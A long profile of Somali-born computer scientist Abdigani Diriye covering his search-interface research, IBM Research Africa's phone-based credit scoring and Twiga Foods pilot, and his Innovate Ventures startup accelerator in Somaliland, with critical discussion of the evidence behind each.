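# Abdigani Diriye: education, research at IBM and work for Somali startups

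## Who is Abdigani Diriye, and what did he research before IBM?

Abdigani Diriye is a Somali-born computer scientist and entrepreneur. He moved to England in 1989. In 2012 he completed his doctorate at University College London (UCL) and co-founded Innovate Ventures, a Somali startup accelerator (a fixed-length programme that gives new companies training and mentors). After a research fellowship at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, he joined IBM Research Africa in Nairobi, where in 2016 he helped develop a way to assess borrowers from their mobile-phone use. By January 2021 he was managing speech research at Amazon, and he later co-founded Odola, a financial-services startup for migrants. Before IBM, he studied how people look for information online and how search engines could help them.

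Sources disagree about Diriye's year of birth and his age when he left Somalia. Amazon Science, Amazon's research site, dates his departure to 1989 and quotes him recalling that he took apart an uncle's radio in Somalia at age seven, which would mean he was born in 1982 or earlier.

*Abdigani Diriye*, a profile on the website of the Next Einstein Forum, which promotes science in Africa, lists a bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics from Queen Mary University of London, a master's in advanced computing from King's College London and a doctorate in computer science from UCL. Ann Blandford of UCL's Interaction Centre and Anastasios Tombros of Queen Mary supervised his doctorate, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, supported it with a studentship.

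Diriye's doctorate combined human-computer interaction (HCI) and information retrieval. HCI is the study of how people use computer systems and how to design systems that suit them. Information retrieval is the study of how to search a large collection for the documents someone needs, and web search engines are its best-known product. Retrieval researchers typically try to put the right documents at the top of the list, while HCI researchers study whether a person can get from a question to an answer, which may take several lists and a lot of reading.

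### Known-item and exploratory search

Diriye's thesis, *Search interfaces for known-item and exploratory search tasks* (2012), addresses the problem of designing search interfaces for people with different tasks. In a known-item search, a person wants something they know exists, while in an exploratory search they are learning about an unfamiliar subject and often cannot describe at first what they need. An interface that suits a quick look-up may do little to help someone explore a subject.

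Diriye, Wilson and colleagues (2010), in *Revisiting Exploratory Search from the HCI Perspective*, gave a matched pair of examples, both about internet telephony (VoIP, short for voice over internet protocol). The known-item task is to identify three VoIP services. In the exploratory task, the person is thinking of buying a VoIP telephone, wants to learn about the technology and the companies behind it, and has to choose the provider and handset that suit them best. Anyone can tell when the first task is finished. The second has no obvious stopping point, because the searcher has to work out along the way what a good answer would be. (The first example stretches the term a little. Someone naming three services has no particular three in mind, only a clear idea of what would count.)

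Other researchers had been making the same distinction under different names for about thirty years. Diriye and his co-authors reduced that work to four factors and suggested what an interface might do for each.

| Factor | In an exploratory task | What the interface could do |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The searcher wants to reach a decision or produce new knowledge | Show searchers what the system takes their aim to be |
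| Search activities | The searcher has to learn, investigate and discover | Offer comparison tools that set out the pros and cons of each option |
| Conceptual complexity | The steps and the target can be vague | Offer filters that show which properties matter, as eBay does for each type of product |
| Procedural complexity | The task takes a number of search actions | Compare services in one place, so that the searcher need not juggle browser tabs |

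The last two are easy to confuse. Diriye and colleagues distinguished them using the task of finding ten years of best papers from CHI, the main HCI conference. The task is easy to understand but takes many steps.

They then added the searcher's existing knowledge, a factor that earlier definitions had mostly overlooked. Someone who knows the industry can skip the learning stage of the VoIP purchase and look up which provider has the best quality of service. The same task can therefore be exploratory for one person and a look-up for another, which is awkward for a designer because the two may well type similar queries.

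The definition is not entirely consistent. It requires an exploratory task to involve several search actions, but Diriye and his co-authors also wrote that neither kind of complexity is critical to whether a task is exploratory, only to how hard it seems. They presented their main claim as a hypothesis that an interface has to address all of the factors to support exploratory search well.

Diriye, Blandford and Tombros ran a more direct test in the same year. They built three search interfaces with different levels of support, tested them on known-item and exploratory tasks, and analysed how participants searched and what they thought of the interfaces. The plainest interface worked better for known-item tasks than for exploratory ones, as they had expected. The richer features helped people explore but distracted them from their goal on well-defined tasks.

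The second result is more useful to a designer because, if extra features distract people, a search company has to decide when to show them and can't just add them all and let people ignore what they don't need. The analysis was qualitative and the researchers called their evidence preliminary, so it suggests the direction of the effect but does not reliably show its size.

Diriye then worked with his two supervisors and Pertti Vakkari to build Search Buddy, a system with features for exploring, filtering and browsing results, and study when people used them. They found patterns in how often, when and in what context searchers used the features. They concluded that designers might do well to fit the features to the stage of the search as well as the type of task.

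### Why people abandon a search

During his doctorate, Diriye also interned at Microsoft Research and at Fuji Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, California, according to NEF. His main paper with Microsoft researchers is *Leaving So Soon?* (2012), which he wrote with Ryen White, Georg Buscher and Susan Dumais. It is about people who run a search, look at the results and leave without clicking on any of them.

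A company that judges its search engine by clicks alone cannot tell whether people who leave without clicking are satisfied. Li and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, had pointed out that some of them are satisfied because the results page itself contained the answer. Others leave because the results are poor. Abualsaud, in *Users, Queries, and Bad Abandonment in Web Search*, calls this bad abandonment and notes that it often leads the searcher to reword the query.

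Diriye and his Microsoft colleagues collected people's reasons for abandoning searches through a retrospective survey and an in-situ method that recorded the reason at the moment the person gave up. The in-situ method makes up for a weakness in the survey, since few people remember much about a search they dropped last week. *Why Searchers Switch*, an earlier paper by Guo, White, Dumais and colleagues, had studied the related question of why people move to a rival search engine. Their reasons included dissatisfaction, a wish for broader coverage and accident.

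Satisfaction was a common reason for abandoning a search, but one abandonment in five had nothing to do with satisfaction, which makes it hard to sort every case into good or bad. *The impact of result diversification on search behaviour* (Maxwell et al., 2019) cites the study, among others, for its list of reasons people stop searching. One of those reasons is running out of time, and a search that ends for that reason is no evidence about the quality of the results.

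The other half of the study was about predicting people's reasons for leaving a search, since a search company can't interrupt every user to ask. The team trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new cases. The classifiers used the query and its results, the person's cursor movements, scrolling and clicks on the results page, and data from the whole search session. Somebody who reads an answer and leaves may never click, but their cursor movements and scrolling can still show where they paused.

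The team reported that the classifiers could learn to predict the reasons "accurately", and argued that a search company could use them to estimate satisfaction for queries without clicks. In 2014 another Microsoft paper, *Context-Aware Web Search Abandonment Prediction*, reported 22% better accuracy than the best existing approach. It criticized earlier models for ignoring how an abandoned query relates to the same person's earlier abandoned queries.

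### Querium

The internship in Palo Alto led to a project with Gene Golovchinsky, a researcher at the Fuji Xerox laboratory. Exploratory searches tend to take several sittings, and people often do them together, but an ordinary search engine treats each query more or less separately. *Querium* (Diriye and Golovchinsky, 2012) presented a system that let users pause a search and resume it later, share it, and work on it with other people.

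Querium combined several search techniques. With relevance feedback, the searcher marks useful results and the system looks for more like them. Query fusion merges the results of several queries into one list. Faceted search narrows a list by properties such as author or date, and search histories record what the searcher has already tried.

The histories seem to have mattered most to Golovchinsky, judging from a passage quoted by the blogger Patrick Durusau. Golovchinsky wrote that engines such as Bing let people return to some recent queries, and that the early system Dialog let them combine the results of old queries. Neither showed people a particular document's history across all their searches on a subject. Someone who has skipped the same article under five different queries may want to read it or hide it, but either way needs to know that it keeps coming up. Golovchinsky did not present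 this idea as new. Durusau quotes him crediting Mark Sanderson's NRT system, which flagged documents that a searcher had already retrieved for the same task, and a system named VOIR, which drew a small chart of each document's retrievals.

The team tried Querium on data from CiteSeer, a digital library of scientific papers. Durusau (2011) passed on their call for participants in *Looking for volunteers for collaborative search study*, and Golovchinsky replied that he particularly wanted teams of two or three people with a shared need for information. He described the trial as a formative evaluation, which designers use to improve a system while they are still developing it.

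*The future is in the past* (2012), by Golovchinsky, Diriye and Tony Dunnigan, describes how the design of Querium, a multi-session search system, evolved. They added new ways of displaying retrieval history, ambient displays (which sit at the edge of the user's attention) and "persuasive elements", features meant to influence how people search. The paper does not show whether people found more, or found it faster, with Querium than with an ordinary search engine and a notebook.

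### Learning from earlier searchers

At Carnegie Mellon, Diriye joined Aniket Kittur, who was studying how one person's online research could save work for the next. For example, in an earlier experiment by Kittur that did not involve Diriye, participants received a "knowledge map", a diagram of how somebody had made sense of a subject. According to Carnegie Mellon's *Picking the Brains of Strangers Improves Efforts To Make Sense*, those who used a map that several previous users had improved said their work was better than when they started from scratch or used a new map. They were judging their own work, which is fairly weak evidence.

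Diriye wrote two papers with Kittur's group. *Costs and benefits of structured information foraging* (Kittur, Peters and colleagues, 2013) is about searchers who record what they find in a structured form. The second paper, *Standing on the Schemas of Giants* (2014), extended this work to include other people. A student on a computing course described it in a 2017 Virginia Tech post with the same main title. A schema here is a person's mental outline of which features of a subject matter and how the options compare on them.

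The group's tool, Clipper, was a browser add-on. As people read, they filled in a short sentence with slots for an item, a judgement and a "dimension", the feature being judged, such as that a Canon T2i camera was good in terms of picture quality. In the first version, everybody worked alone. Kittur, Andrew Peters, Diriye and Michael Bove then pooled the dimensions users had entered, so that someone new to cameras would get suggestions, while typing, based on the entries of people who had already researched them. Clipper took account of how many people had entered each dimension, on the theory that popular ones were generally more valuable. At the end, it put everything the user had clipped into a table.

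The four researchers tested this in a controlled experiment that compared people who could see others' dimensions with people who gathered information alone. People's dimensions overlapped significantly, and those that more people shared got higher usefulness ratings. People with access to others' work also formed schemas that were more useful, more typical of the subject and better structured.

I would discount the middle one of those three gains, some readers may object, and the student's questions suggest why: users are suggestible.

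Someone who picks from a list of popular dimensions will almost inevitably choose a typical set, so the gains in usefulness and structure matter more. The student also asked whether majority taste might steer people away from features they would otherwise care about, and whether a method that works for cameras would work for less concrete subjects.

Diriye later told Amazon Science that this research increased the speed and depth of people's sensemaking across various fields. The experiment supports his claim about depth better than his claim about speed. The team had predicted that people with access to others' dimensions would come up with the useful ones earlier, and the student reported that the predictions held up overall.

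### How much has he published?

NEF credits Diriye with over 35 papers and patents, and other profiles give totals from over 30 to over 50. In April 2024, his page on dblp, a public computer science bibliography, listed his thesis and 18 conference papers, dated from 2009 to 2019. dblp does not count patents, and it misses some papers, including the 2010 one with the VoIP examples. The profiles could therefore be right, but patents and minor papers would have to make up a large share of the higher totals.

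Thirteen of the 18 conference papers appeared by 2014 and are about search. Diriye is first author of nine of them. The other five, from 2017 and 2019, cover subjects such as school records, customer service in Kenya and lending. He is first author of none of those, as one might expect of someone who had begun to manage other researchers.

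## What did he build at IBM Research Africa, and what is known of its results?

Diriye's best-known work at IBM Research Africa is a credit-scoring system that uses a person's phone and mobile-money records to estimate how likely they are to repay a loan. Neither IBM nor NEF gives the dates of his employment. The Nairobi laboratory opened in 2013 (IBM, 2017) and his work on the scoring system dates from 2016, so he probably joined between those years. NEF still listed him as a research scientist and manager there in 2018, so he left for Amazon between then and January 2021.

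In August 2017 IBM described him as the leader of its financial services research group, which worked on making financial services easier to use in Africa. The four papers dblp lists for him from that year cover more than finance. One is about lending, and another is about using Twitter data to develop an agent that answers customers' questions in English and Swahili, meant for Kenyan customer service. The other two are about schools. One reports on deploying a large school census system, and the other studies students' engagement and performance with learning technology in an African classroom.

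### Borrowers without a credit history

A bank deciding on a loan usually looks at how the applicant has handled earlier debts. Someone who has never borrowed from a formal lender has no such history and can't build one until somebody lends to them. In *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, Björkegren and Grissen (2019) explain that lenders in developing countries rarely risk lending to such applicants because borrowers there often have little collateral (property a lender can take if the borrower defaults) and the courts are of limited help in recovering the money. A lender could interview applicants in person, but that is expensive for a small loan.

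Singhal and ElShazly wrote *Cracking the Credit Code* (2026) for the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private-sector arm. They put the number of adults without a bank account at 1.3 billion and the number without an adequate credit history at 3 billion. The second number is much larger because a bank account alone does not give a person a record of borrowing.

Many of these people have phones, and in East Africa many use mobile money, an account held with a phone operator that lets them store, send and receive money without a bank. The Kenyan operator Safaricom launched its service, M-Pesa, in 2007. In 2012 Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa added M-Shwari, which used phone records to decide who could have a small loan. Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026), in *Risk, Data, Alignment*, count its scoring model among the first well-documented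 experiments of this kind. So by 2016 the basic idea was several years old. NEF credits Diriye's team with using "new data sources", which is a fair description for banking in general but less so for Kenya.

### From phone records to a loan offer

IBM disclosed little about its system. Rob Goodier reported in ImpactAlpha, an investment news site, that the algorithm used 100 data points from mobile phones. Diriye named three of its inputs: how much airtime a person uses, how much mobile money passes through their account, and how often they top up a prepaid phone.

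Phone-based credit scoring generally works like this:

1. A lender or phone operator gathers the phone records of people who have already borrowed, from the period before they took the loan.
2. Analysts turn the records into features, which are numbers that describe each person's habits. A year's list of 208 top-ups becomes an average of four a week.
3. A machine-learning program compares the features with what happened to each loan and learns which combinations tend to go with repayment. This is the training step.
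4. The trained program scores a new applicant, and the lender uses the score to decide whether to lend and how much. For example, Eshandi, a lender in Zambia, automatically approves very small loans when the score is above 0.9, according to Singhal and ElShazly.

IBM supplied the scores, and other organizations made the loans. Diriye told Amazon Science that his team "white-labeled" the platform, so banks, government institutions and businesses could offer it under their own names. Borrowers would have had little reason to know that IBM was involved, which makes the system's use hard to trace from outside.

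Björkegren and Grissen suggest that some features might predict repayment because steady phone use may reflect careful budgeting, and use that repeats monthly may indicate a salary. Other features have a less obvious connection to repayment. Tala, an American lender that uses more than 10,000 data points, told Goodier that in the Philippines zombie racing games were a sign of slightly lower trustworthiness. Some of these patterns are coincidences, and a program that relies on them may make poor predictions about new customers. Diriye's three examples are more clearly related to money, though he did not explain how each affected the score.

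### Launching in a country with no repayment data

The training step needs data on past borrowers, which a lender entering a new country doesn't have. Skyler Speakman, a colleague of Diriye's at IBM Research Africa, addressed this problem in a 2017 talk, *Three Population Covariate Shift for Mobile Phone-based Credit Scoring*.

The lender can use repayment records from another country, but people there may use their phones differently. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and usually correct for it by giving more weight to the old records that most resemble the new population. Here that population is future borrowers in the new country, and nobody knows yet who they will be. They will also differ from phone users in general, because people choose whether to apply for a loan.

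Speakman's approach used three populations that a lender can observe: mobile-money users in the original country, the borrowers among them, and users in the new country. The aim was to predict how a fourth group, the new country's borrowers, would repay.

In an invented example, people who top up every day are 20% of users in the original country but 40% of borrowers. They are twice as common among borrowers as among users, while everyone else is three quarters as common (60% against 80%). If people who top up daily are 30% of users in the new country, the same ratios give 60 of them (30 × 2) for every 52.5 other borrowers (70 × 0.75), so they should make up about 53% of borrowers there. The lender can then reweight the original repayment records to match that mix.

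This only works if people with similar phone habits make similar decisions about borrowing and repaying in both countries, which the lender cannot check until the first loans fall due. Mwesigwa and colleagues report that Speakman's team used one East African country's data to launch a loan product in another. Diriye was not an author of the team's 2018 paper on the method, but two of its three authors, Srihari Sridharan and Isaac Markus, wrote other papers with him, so he may have mainly managed this work.

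### How many people did the system reach?

In August 2017 IBM said the system was "now giving millions of people access to micro-loans" through phone apps, for purposes such as medical emergencies and running a small business. NEF makes a slightly different claim, that lenders were using the technology to score millions of people in East Africa. An operator can score all of its customers whether or not they want a loan, so the number of loans could be far smaller than the number of people scored.

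IBM's claim most likely means that millions of people could have applied for loans and a much smaller number borrowed. The only sum of money on record comes from Unlock Blockchain, a news site, which mentions an earlier IBM scoring project with an African bank and a mobile operator that led to more than $3 million in loans. If this was the same system, and a million people had borrowed, they would have received about $3 each. At $30 a loan, $3 million would fund 100,000 loans, though lending may have grown later.

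It is even less clear how well the scores predicted repayment. Tala told Goodier it had a repayment rate of more than 90% across a million customers, but IBM and its clients, which included a large African bank and a leading telecom company, declined to comment further. The missing figures include the default rate, the share of applicants who got loans, and any comparison with how the lenders had chosen borrowers before.

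Better evidence that phone records can predict repayment comes from South America. Björkegren and Grissen studied 7,068 customers of a phone company there who had moved from prepaid plans to monthly bills, which gave each customer about $30 of credit a month. Eleven percent defaulted. The researchers extracted about 5,500 features from each customer's call and text records from before the switch and tested how well these predicted who would pay.

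They measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen customer who paid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. For customers with some credit history, the phone models scored between 0.61 and 0.76, while models using credit-bureau records scored between 0.51 and 0.57. The phone models did about as well for people without bank records. The fifth of customers rated riskiest were 2.8 times as likely to default as the fifth rated safest.

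This accuracy is useful, though far from perfect. A lender normally sees repayment only from the people it approved, so it learns little about those it turned away. The study avoided this problem because the South American company had deliberately accepted customers with all sorts of credit records, including none.

However, the study did not test IBM's system, and its data overlapped little with what Diriye described. The data had no top-ups, balances or mobile-money transactions. Björkegren and Grissen expected richer data to improve the predictions, which would favour IBM's system. But the customers they studied owed a phone bill, and the company could cut off their service if they didn't pay, whereas a cash lender may have less leverage.

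### The Twiga Foods pilot

The laboratory gave more detail about a later project with Twiga Foods, a Kenyan company that supplies produce to kiosks. Andrew Kinai, the project's lead engineer, wrote the 2017 lending paper *Asset-Based Lending via a Secure Distributed Platform* with Markus, Erick Oduor and Diriye. It concerns a related idea, lending against a borrower's assets. NEF's *IBM and Twiga Foods Introduce Blockchain-Based MicroFinancing for Food Kiosk Owners* credits Diriye and another manager, Komminist Weldemariam, with championing the Twiga project's deployment, rather than with designing it.

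According to GTR's *IBM's latest blockchain venture brings microfinancing to Africa's SMEs*, the pilot involved 220 small food retailers and lasted eight weeks. A program scored each retailer based on its purchase and repayment history. When Twiga delivered an order, the retailer received a text message with loan options and replied to choose one. Abuya (2018) quotes Kinai as saying that text messages worked for a range of users, including some with limited IT skills. A blockchain, a shared record that no participant can change alone, tracked each loan from application to repayment.

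The average loan was about $30. Retailers paid 1% interest for four days or 2% for eight, so borrowing $30 for eight days cost 60 cents. Both rates equal about 91% a year without compounding, because a year has about 91 four-day periods.

Even at that high rate, a retailer who buys tomatoes on Monday and sells them at a decent profit by Thursday can easily afford 30 cents in interest. The rate matters more to someone who borrows for every delivery. A kiosk owner who owed $30 all year would pay about $27 in interest.

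Unlock Blockchain reported that order sizes rose by 30% and retailers' profits by an average of 6%, and IBM gave the same figures in sponsored content on CNN's website. Neither account gives a repayment rate, probably the first thing a bank would ask for, or describes a comparison group. The pilot ran at the end of the year, so seasonal demand could account for some of the increase. It was also small. Unlock Blockchain put the number of loans at "more than 220", and if the total was close to that, the loans came to about $6,600 altogether.

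No banks took part in the pilot. IBM and Twiga planned to bring in lenders and expand to other suppliers and countries by the end of 2018. In 2019, GTR's *How alternative data is helping Africa's small businesses access finance* still called the platform a concept and mentioned only the pilot's 220 retailers.

### Digital lending since then

Lenders now routinely use the kind of data Diriye described. African Business' *Banks and fintechs drive surge in AI-approved loans* (2025) describes Qwikloan, a South African service from the mobile operator MTN and the lending company JUMO. It offers loans of 250 to 10,000 rand (about $13 to $540) based on mobile-money transactions, airtime purchases and past repayments, and approval takes minutes.

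The results in Kenya have been mixed at best. Mwesigwa and colleagues observed four credit-scoring startups in Nairobi over nine months in 2025 and interviewed 30 people who work in lending and related fields. They describe accusations that digital lenders charge more than 100% a year, shame debtors publicly and violate customers' privacy. Default rates on digital loans have reached 40%. By 2020 more than 2.6 million people had negative listings at Kenya's credit bureaus, and about 15% of them owed less than $2.

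These criticisms are not about IBM's system, but the blacklisting is relevant to it because phone-based credit scoring is supposed to help people who have no credit history. Someone who takes a tiny loan and misses the payment can end up with a bad history, which may be worse than none. Some borrowers pay off one digital loan by taking another. The first lender will count that as a success even though the borrower is still in debt, so a high repayment rate is weak evidence that a loan helped the borrower.

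The privacy problem may be easier to reduce. Several of the startups wanted access to customers' text messages, because mobile-money receipts arrive by text. But Mwesigwa and colleagues also cite a study by Shema at a Rwandan phone company, which found that using only airtime top-ups, one of Diriye's three examples, gave results comparable to those from much more intrusive data.

Singhal and ElShazly are more optimistic. They mapped 448 companies that work on alternative credit scoring, interviewed more than 30 experts, and concluded that these methods are opening up credit to first-time borrowers. They emphasize the results for women, who at Eshandi had slightly higher scores than men and were more likely to receive repeat loans. The IFC invests in lenders, so it has a stake in this conclusion. Data on scores and repeat loans also cannot show whether borrowers' lives improved.

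Singhal and ElShazly add that the gains for women are largely incidental. Few models account for gender, and only 12% of the companies mention women in their public materials. The World Bank Group officials who introduce the report urge lenders to build in fairness and monitor results for women and men separately.

That is hard to do if the lender never recorded which borrowers were women. Coston, Ramamurthy and colleagues studied this problem in *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes*, with mobile-money loans in East Africa as one of two cases. The team, mostly from IBM and including Speakman, wanted different groups to receive similar scores when a lender moves into a new market. They proposed two ways of reweighting the data, one for when attributes such as sex are missing in the new market and one for when they are missing in the original market.

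### Bias and privacy in the training data

Diriye's last paper in dblp, from 2019, addresses a related problem. An outside expert checking a scoring model for unfairness needs to see the data behind it, but that data contains sensitive personal information. *Analysis Bias in Sensitive Personal Information Used to Train Financial Models* (Bryant, Cintas and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a synthetic copy could replace the real data. The conference record, which gives a slightly different title, lists Diriye among six authors. The preprint lists only the other five, so his contribution is uncertain.

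The team made the copies with a variational autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. The first half compresses each record into a set of probabilities, and the second learns to rebuild records from the compressed form. Once trained, the network can generate new records that follow the overall patterns of the originals without matching them one to one.

The researchers used two public datasets, neither of them about African borrowers. One was US census data on whether people earned above a certain income, and the other recorded whether a Portuguese bank's customers took up a savings product. They made five versions of each dataset with different amounts of bias, then a synthetic copy of every version, for a total of 20 datasets. They compared women with men in the census data, and customers contacted by landline with those contacted by mobile phone in the bank data.

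They used two measures of group bias. Statistical parity difference subtracts one group's rate of good outcomes from the other's, and disparate impact divides one by the other. If 10% of women and 30% of men earn above the threshold, the difference is -20 percentage points and the ratio is about 0.33. A third measure, consistency, measures individual bias by comparing each person's outcome with those of the five most similar people.

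The group measures in the synthetic data closely followed those in the real data, with correlations of 0.96 for statistical parity difference and 0.98 for disparate impact (1 would be a perfect match in pattern). The correlation was -0.34 for consistency, which measures whether similar people receive similar outcomes. An auditor working from the synthetic data could probably tell which versions treated women worse as a group, but might miss that two very similar people had received different outcomes.

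The high correlations show that bias in the copies rose and fell with bias in the originals, but the amounts could still differ. Bryant and colleagues found that the census copies tracked changes in scale less closely than the bank copies did. They did not report trying to identify real people from the synthetic records. They argue that privacy is protected because the synthetic and real records do not match one-to-one, but a network can sometimes reproduce an unusual record almost exactly.

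## What did he do for Somali startups, and what recognition did he receive?

Diriye's main work for Somali startups was Innovate Ventures, which he helped found in 2012. It began as a two-week coding camp in Somalia for about 15 people and grew into a startup accelerator with a small investment fund. He told Elizabeth Woyke (2017), for *Innovators Under 35*, that the camp took him back to Africa for the first time in more than two decades. Christian (2017) reported in WIRED that internet access at one early class was so poor that downloading a 100-megabyte programming tool was nearly impossible.

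Koba (2022), in *Somalia*, writes that Diriye had two co-founders. One was Warda Dirir, whom VC4A's *Innovate Ventures announces 2017 cohort of Somali startups* (2017) quotes, but the other is hard to identify. Koba adds that Diriye co-founded a professional network, Worldwide Somali Students and Professionals, in 2011 and led it until 2015. NEF calls it the largest professional body for Somalis but gives no membership figure.

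### From coding camp to accelerator

In 2015 Innovate Ventures ran a five-month incubator with two nonprofits that gave young Somalis employment training. Five startups took sessions in marketing, accounting and product design, and one of them won about $2,500.

The accelerator followed in 2016 in Hargeisa, the capital of Somaliland. Somaliland declared independence from Somalia in 1991 and has its own government, but most countries still regard it as part of Somalia. Startups from both could apply, but founders from Mogadishu, Somalia's capital, had to be willing to spend 10 weeks (later 12) in Hargeisa.

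Innovate Ventures worked with Oxfam and VC4Africa (now VC4A) through Work in Progress!, a project to help young people in Egypt, Nigeria and Somalia find jobs or start businesses. The Netherlands funded the project, according to VC4A's *Mentor-Driven Capital fireside chat*. VC4A, an online platform that connects African startups with investors, helped to recruit applicants at workshops in July 2016 and generally supplies its partners with online tools, contacts and expertise. The third partner was Telesom, Somaliland's largest phone company. In their announcements, the partners do not specify what Telesom contributed or who put money into the investment fund.

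The organizers had hoped for about 50 applicants in 2016 and got more than 180, then over 400 in 2017. They judged each startup on its application, team, product viability and traction (signs that customers already wanted what it sold). Twenty applicants went to a one-week bootcamp and 10 stayed for the full programme. The organizers seem to have defined "tech startup" broadly, because the 10 included an electrical engineering firm, a printing company and a décor company as well as IT providers and an online clothes shop.

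| Year | Programme | Applicants | Participants | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Two-week coding camp | Not published | About 15 people | None reported |
| 2015 | Five-month incubator | Not published | 5 startups | About $2,500 to one winner |
| 2016 | 10-week accelerator | Over 180 | 10 or 11 startups | $15,000 shared by four |
| 2017 | 12-week accelerator | Over 400 | 10 startups | Up to $15,000 offered |
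| 2018 | 12-week accelerator | Not published | 12 places | Up to $30,000 offered |
| 2019 and 2020 | 12-week accelerator | Not published | 12 places a year | Up to $30,000 a year offered |
| 2021 | 12-week accelerator | Not published | 12 places | Up to $20,000 offered |

Each programme ended with a Demo Day, when the startups presented their businesses to judges or investors. The fund invested in the best ones in return for a share of each company. VC4A's *2019 Innovate Accelerator Program* (2019) also promised training, mentors, media coverage and access to telecom companies and banks. It did not give the size of the fund's share.

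The awards Diriye described to MIT Technology Review were small, totaling $17,500, with $2,500 given in 2015 and $15,000 in 2016. Four winners shared the $15,000, according to VC4A's *Somali accelerator graduates receive $15,000 investment at Hargeisa Demo Day* (2016). Guriyagleel, a property rental site, and Muraadso, an online retailer, got $5,000 each, while SomSite got $3,000 and Hargeisa Daily Media got $2,000. Alina Vinogradova of VC4Africa argued in 2017 that small investments "go a long way" in Somaliland.

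The amount the fund invested later is less clear. Mulligan (2018) reported that four startups would get up to $30,000 each that year. Connecting Africa's *Innovate Ventures Accelerator in Somaliland Now Open for Applications* seems to give $30,000 as the total, which is more plausible because the fund had until then invested less than $50,000 across all its graduates.

Connecting Africa put the number of graduates at 25, which matches the earlier cohorts if 10 startups finished in 2016. By May 2020 the totals were over 50 graduates and almost $100,000, according to Disrupt Africa's *Applications open for 30k Somali accelerator programme* (2020). VC4A's *2021 Innovate Accelerator Program* (2021) put them at over 60 graduates and almost $200,000. In November 2022 Koba gave lower figures, more than 54 startups and over $150,000. A cautious reader might trust the lower figures more, but all of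 the figures appear to come from Innovate Ventures itself. None of these sources reports how many of the startups survived.

### Muraadso

Saed Mohamed, Abdiqani Ibrahim and Hamse Musa founded Muraadso to sell mainly electronics online. According to the BBC's *Somalia's 'touch and feel' e-commerce hit*, Mohamed pitched it to Innovate Ventures in 2015 and Diriye turned it down, but the team kept trying, got into the programme and won. VC4A's report dates the win to 2016 and says Muraadso shared it with Guriyagleel, so Muraadso may have missed the 2015 incubator and joined the accelerator a year later.

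The online shop "failed miserably" at first, Mohamed told the BBC. Few people in Somalia had bank accounts, and less than a third could get online. (An earlier article, *Somalia's young entrepreneurs are finding their way in the new global economy* (Dahir, 2016), put internet use at 1.8%.) Muraadso then opened shops in three cities, where people could handle a phone or a laptop before buying it. Customers could have goods delivered, and could pay in cash on delivery or through Zaad, a mobile-money service. They no longer had to trust an unfamiliar website with their money before seeing the goods.

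Sales rose sharply after that. The BBC reported turnover of about $40,000 a month, and Diriye said that the company had grown from three people to dozens and wanted to raise more money. He called it the most successful startup that Innovate Ventures had taken on. The turnover figure doesn't show whether the company made a profit, since a retailer with three shops and dozens of staff could have high costs.

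The accelerator's part in this growth is uncertain. Dahir (2018) reported in *Somalia's e-commerce businesses are rising against all odds* that Muraadso's rival Saami Online expanded without outside investment. Its founder, Sami Gabas, started with a laptop and $25 after losing his job in 2014. Four years later he had eight employees and five offices, although local banks and businessmen had given him encouragement but no money. The accelerator's training and $5,000 may well have helped Muraadso, but demand for online shopping was growing anyway.

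In a January 2021 interview with Amazon Science, Diriye still described Muraadso's mix of shops and online orders in the present tense. Later news of the company is hard to find. Dahir's 2018 article covers Saami Online and three other Somali online businesses but does not mention Muraadso.

### Was it Somalia's first accelerator?

Quartz (2018) credited Diriye with establishing Somalia's first tech incubator and startup accelerator in 2012. They probably were the country's first, but 2012 is too early for both. Innovate Ventures taught coding that year, ran its incubator in 2015 and started the accelerator in 2016.

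The best-known competitor for the title is iRise, a hub in Mogadishu. Ainte (2021), one of its founders, dates it to 2017. The World Bank called it Mogadishu's first innovation hub in a post written after October 2017, when iRise was about to launch its first incubation programme. By then Innovate Ventures had run an incubator and two accelerators. Kenya's iHub trained 90 Somali refugees to develop Android apps in 2016, but the course did not fund companies. Innovate Ventures' accelerator ran in Hargeisa, so people who treat Somaliland as a separate country might prefer to call it Somaliland's first.

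Innovate Ventures may no longer be running programmes. The latest one publicly listed appears to be the 2021 accelerator, which VC4A advertised with a July deadline. The organization's VC4A profile, *Innovate Ventures*, was still online in July 2026, but that is weak evidence of activity because organizations often leave old profiles up. Diriye was director of Innovate Ventures in 2016 and was on its board by January 2021.

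### Awards and fellowships in 2017

In May 2017 TED, which organizes conferences of short talks, chose Diriye as one of 21 new TED Fellows. IBM said TED had picked him for his research on mobile financial services and for his accelerator. Anyone over 18 could apply. The program's director, Tom Rielly, said TED considered candidates' "grit", collaborative spirit and potential as well as their accomplishments, according to Pulse Kenya's *Meet 5 African trailblazers from East Africa on the TEDGlobal 2017 list* (2017). Fellows received a place at a TED conference, workshops, a retreat and professional coaching. TED said in its announcement, which the Aspen Institute reproduced, that Somalia was represented in the class for the first time.

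Diriye spoke at the TEDGlobal conference in Arusha, Tanzania, that August. Thrive Global's *Innovation and Inspiration from TEDGlobal 2017* (2017) lists him among 18 Fellows who addressed an audience of more than 700. He had told Christian that he would talk about the state of the Somali tech scene, his part in it and how others could help. There does not seem to be a public recording of his talk.

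He also became a Next Einstein Forum (NEF) Fellow in 2017, according to Koba. This fellowship was more about his science. NEF's profile describes his credit-scoring work at length and mentions the accelerator in one sentence. It lists his "Einstein Challenge" as developing ways for people to use their own data securely to get services such as finance and health care. Diriye applied partly to encourage young Africans to go into science. In March 2018 he was on the programme of NEF's global gathering, in a session for Fellows and another on African fintech.

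MIT Technology Review named him one of its 35 Innovators Under 35 in August 2017. IBM described a selection process with several stages:

1. The public, the magazine's editors and its international partners submitted hundreds of nominations.
2. The editors cut these to about 80 people, who sent descriptions of their work and letters of reference.
3. Outside judges rated the finalists on originality and impact.
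4. The editors used the ratings to choose the final list.

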